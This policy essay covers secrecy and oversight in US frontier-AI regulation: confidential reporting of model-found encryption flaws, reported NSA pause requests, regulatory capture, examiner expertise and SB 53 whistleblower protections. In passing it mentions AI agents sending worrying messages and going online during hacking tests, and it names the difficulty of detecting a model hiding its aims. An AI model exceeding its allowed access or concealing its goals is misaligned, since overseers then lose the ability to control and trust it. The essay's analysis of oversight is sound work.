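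People in other countries depend on the same cryptography, but the joint statement mentions reporting only to the US government. The AI Office could ask about the models if they came under the AI Act, but an American lab might not feel free to answer. In the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) notes that it was unclear in October whether the American framework, which was still unpublished, prevented labs from sharing models with foreign governments.

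Independent cryptographers can judge the labs by a standard that does not depend on the labs' frameworks. Security researchers who find a serious flaw usually warn the people who can fix it, give them time and then publish. The labs' behaviour broadly fits this custom, and so does what Anthropic did in July, when it described its attacks openly because they did not affect any system in current use. The custom supports judging labs by reasonable care, since a profession's settled practice can supply the standard that a lab failed to write. But cryptographers cannot judge whether the labs are keeping quiet for too long without knowing which algorithm is weak and how many people still use it.

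Without the dates, outsiders cannot check even the labs' claim that they reported the weaknesses "promptly". VandeHei writes that the labs and the administration had been discussing the subject privately since the summer.

### What the public learned

The government's announcements were confusing. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) compares two notices from 2 December. In one, three federal bodies including the NSA found no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, the NSA alone described the flaws as "a significant threat" to the systems that keep sensitive information safe. Both could be true if the threat is serious but not urgent, but readers could not tell whether the agencies meant that.

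Reports also conflict on whether the government tried to stop the research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the agency asked both labs to pause and to limit any further work to a small team coordinating with it. VandeHei also reports a request from the administration, but says it is unclear whether all the labs complied. According to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), the NSA pushed back on such reports on 8 December. The joint statement does not mention a request, but it cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. The public therefore cannot tell whether officials asked for a pause or whether the labs agreed to one, and cannot judge whether a pause would have been wise.

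### The case for confidential access, and its price

Secrecy was clearly justified for some of this. A lab that could speak only in public could not have told the government anything useful without also telling attackers where to look. Confidential access also lets a lab admit a doubt or mistake before it knows how serious the problem is. If every such admission moved share prices or led to a lawsuit, staff would have good reason to put less in writing. VandeHei calls the cooperation over encryption "smart, proactive thinking".

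But the regulator can make mistakes too, and confidentiality hides them. If officials misunderstand a lab's report and let a dangerous model through, the public can't tell they were wrong as long as nothing goes wrong. A regulator that is too strict is equally hard to detect, because no one gets to see whether a blocked model would have been safe.

The need for secrecy also varies with the information. The details of a codebreaking method are dangerous, but it is much harder to see how attackers would benefit from knowing how long a review lasts, who makes the decision or whether a company can appeal. The White House has withheld its whole framework, including these procedures, which is far more secrecy than the cryptography findings require.

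### Capture

Regulators can come to share the interests of the companies they oversee. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework that would govern them, while safety advocates and American allies were still waiting to see it. The White House said it was also talking to many other companies.

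Labs know which tests are practical, so consulting them is not in itself regulatory capture. But outsiders cannot compare the draft with the final text to see whose suggestions the government accepted. If the government published the draft, a competitor or a safety group could object that a clause suited only three companies.

Resident examiners have stronger reasons to favor the lab, because they depend on its staff for help every day and may hope to work there later. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long limited how many years an inspector can stay at one plant, partly for this reason. Rotation would be harder with AI because there are so few labs, and an examiner who moved to another lab would take the first lab's secrets to a competitor. Firm rules on confidentiality and later employment would help, although they might discourage some of the few qualified people from applying.

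### Expertise

An authority with full access may still lack the expertise to understand what it sees. VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the staff and skills to test the best models by attacking them. That is a reason to involve it, but most of its expertise is in cryptography and cyberattack, not in biology or in detecting whether a model is hiding its aims.

In comments on a blueprint for federal oversight, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, argued that requiring labs to pass a government review before release restricts them only as far as CAISI has the people and tools to keep up. It added that, with roughly five frontier labs, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a market of private assessors from scratch.

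The number of reviews looks manageable. If five labs each submitted six models a year and every review took 30 days, two or three reviews would be under way at once, on average. But each review might need hackers, biologists and specialists in model behaviour, and labs can pay them much more than a government can.

Testing before release also has limits that more staff would not remove. Just Security, a law and policy site, points out that drug approval is an imperfect guide for AI because a drug has a fixed formula, while a model's behaviour changes with further training, how people use it and the systems it connects to. An approval could therefore go out of date if a company later gave the model internet access. A regulator could require another review after such changes, but it would first have to learn about them.

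### Political control

A government that can hold back a model can use that power against its critics. The Center for American Progress points to the administration's legal fight with Anthropic, which the Defense Department had tried to designate a "supply chain risk" before the Commerce Department restricted its models. The think tank also imagines officials giving one political party early access to a powerful model but not the other, or delaying a company's release to help a competitor. It offers no evidence that either has happened, and it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

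Defenders of the administration can argue that a serious threat to national security sometimes requires action before a court or Congress can examine it. This is a good argument for temporary emergency powers, but a weaker one for withholding the reasons once the emergency is over. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, provided that the government discloses them, companies can challenge them in court and Congress can override them. A judge could examine secret evidence in private, as American courts already do in some national security cases. Even then, a company might decide not to sue because it needs the government's goodwill for its next model.

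### What employees can report

Employees can tell an authority things that a lab left out of its reports and an examiner never thought to ask about. SB 53 protects those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. These provisions do not protect them if they go to a journalist instead.

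An employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the lab's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the lab has violated SB 53, which includes breaking its own framework. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such concerns and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

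Someone at OpenAI who saw the agents' messages in May would have had trouble using the first ground. The messages were a warning sign, but few people would have concluded from them that more than 50 lives or $1 billion in property were at risk. The second ground depends on what the lab has promised, so a precise framework protects employees as well as informing the public. If the lab has promised that agents will have no internet access during hacking tests, an employee who sees them online can report a breach. If it has promised only "appropriate" controls, the employee has to argue about what is appropriate, perhaps against the employer's lawyers.

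Other staff have some protection under an older California law, which bars employers from retaliating against any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to a public authority. An engineer outside the safety team could therefore report that a lab had violated its framework, but would have less protection when reporting a danger that broke no rule.

An earlier version of SB 53 protected contractors, but legislators removed them to reduce opposition. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. This matters because labs give outside workers sensitive jobs. For example, a contractor who noticed that Anthropic's classifiers were not screening contractors' conversations could not have relied on SB 53 when reporting it. The law protects reports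 to public authorities and people inside the company, not to competitors, which should ease any fear companies may have that wider protection would encourage leaks of trade secrets.

Congress could extend whistleblower protection to the whole country. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* notes that a federal draft from June 2026 included whistleblower provisions. But such a law would do little for employees who cannot find out what the rules are. A critic quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* complained that the administration was classifying how its review works even though most lab staff have no security clearance. If a lab submitted a weaker version of its model for review, or ignored the limits on internal access, engineers who saw this might not know that the lab had broken a rule.
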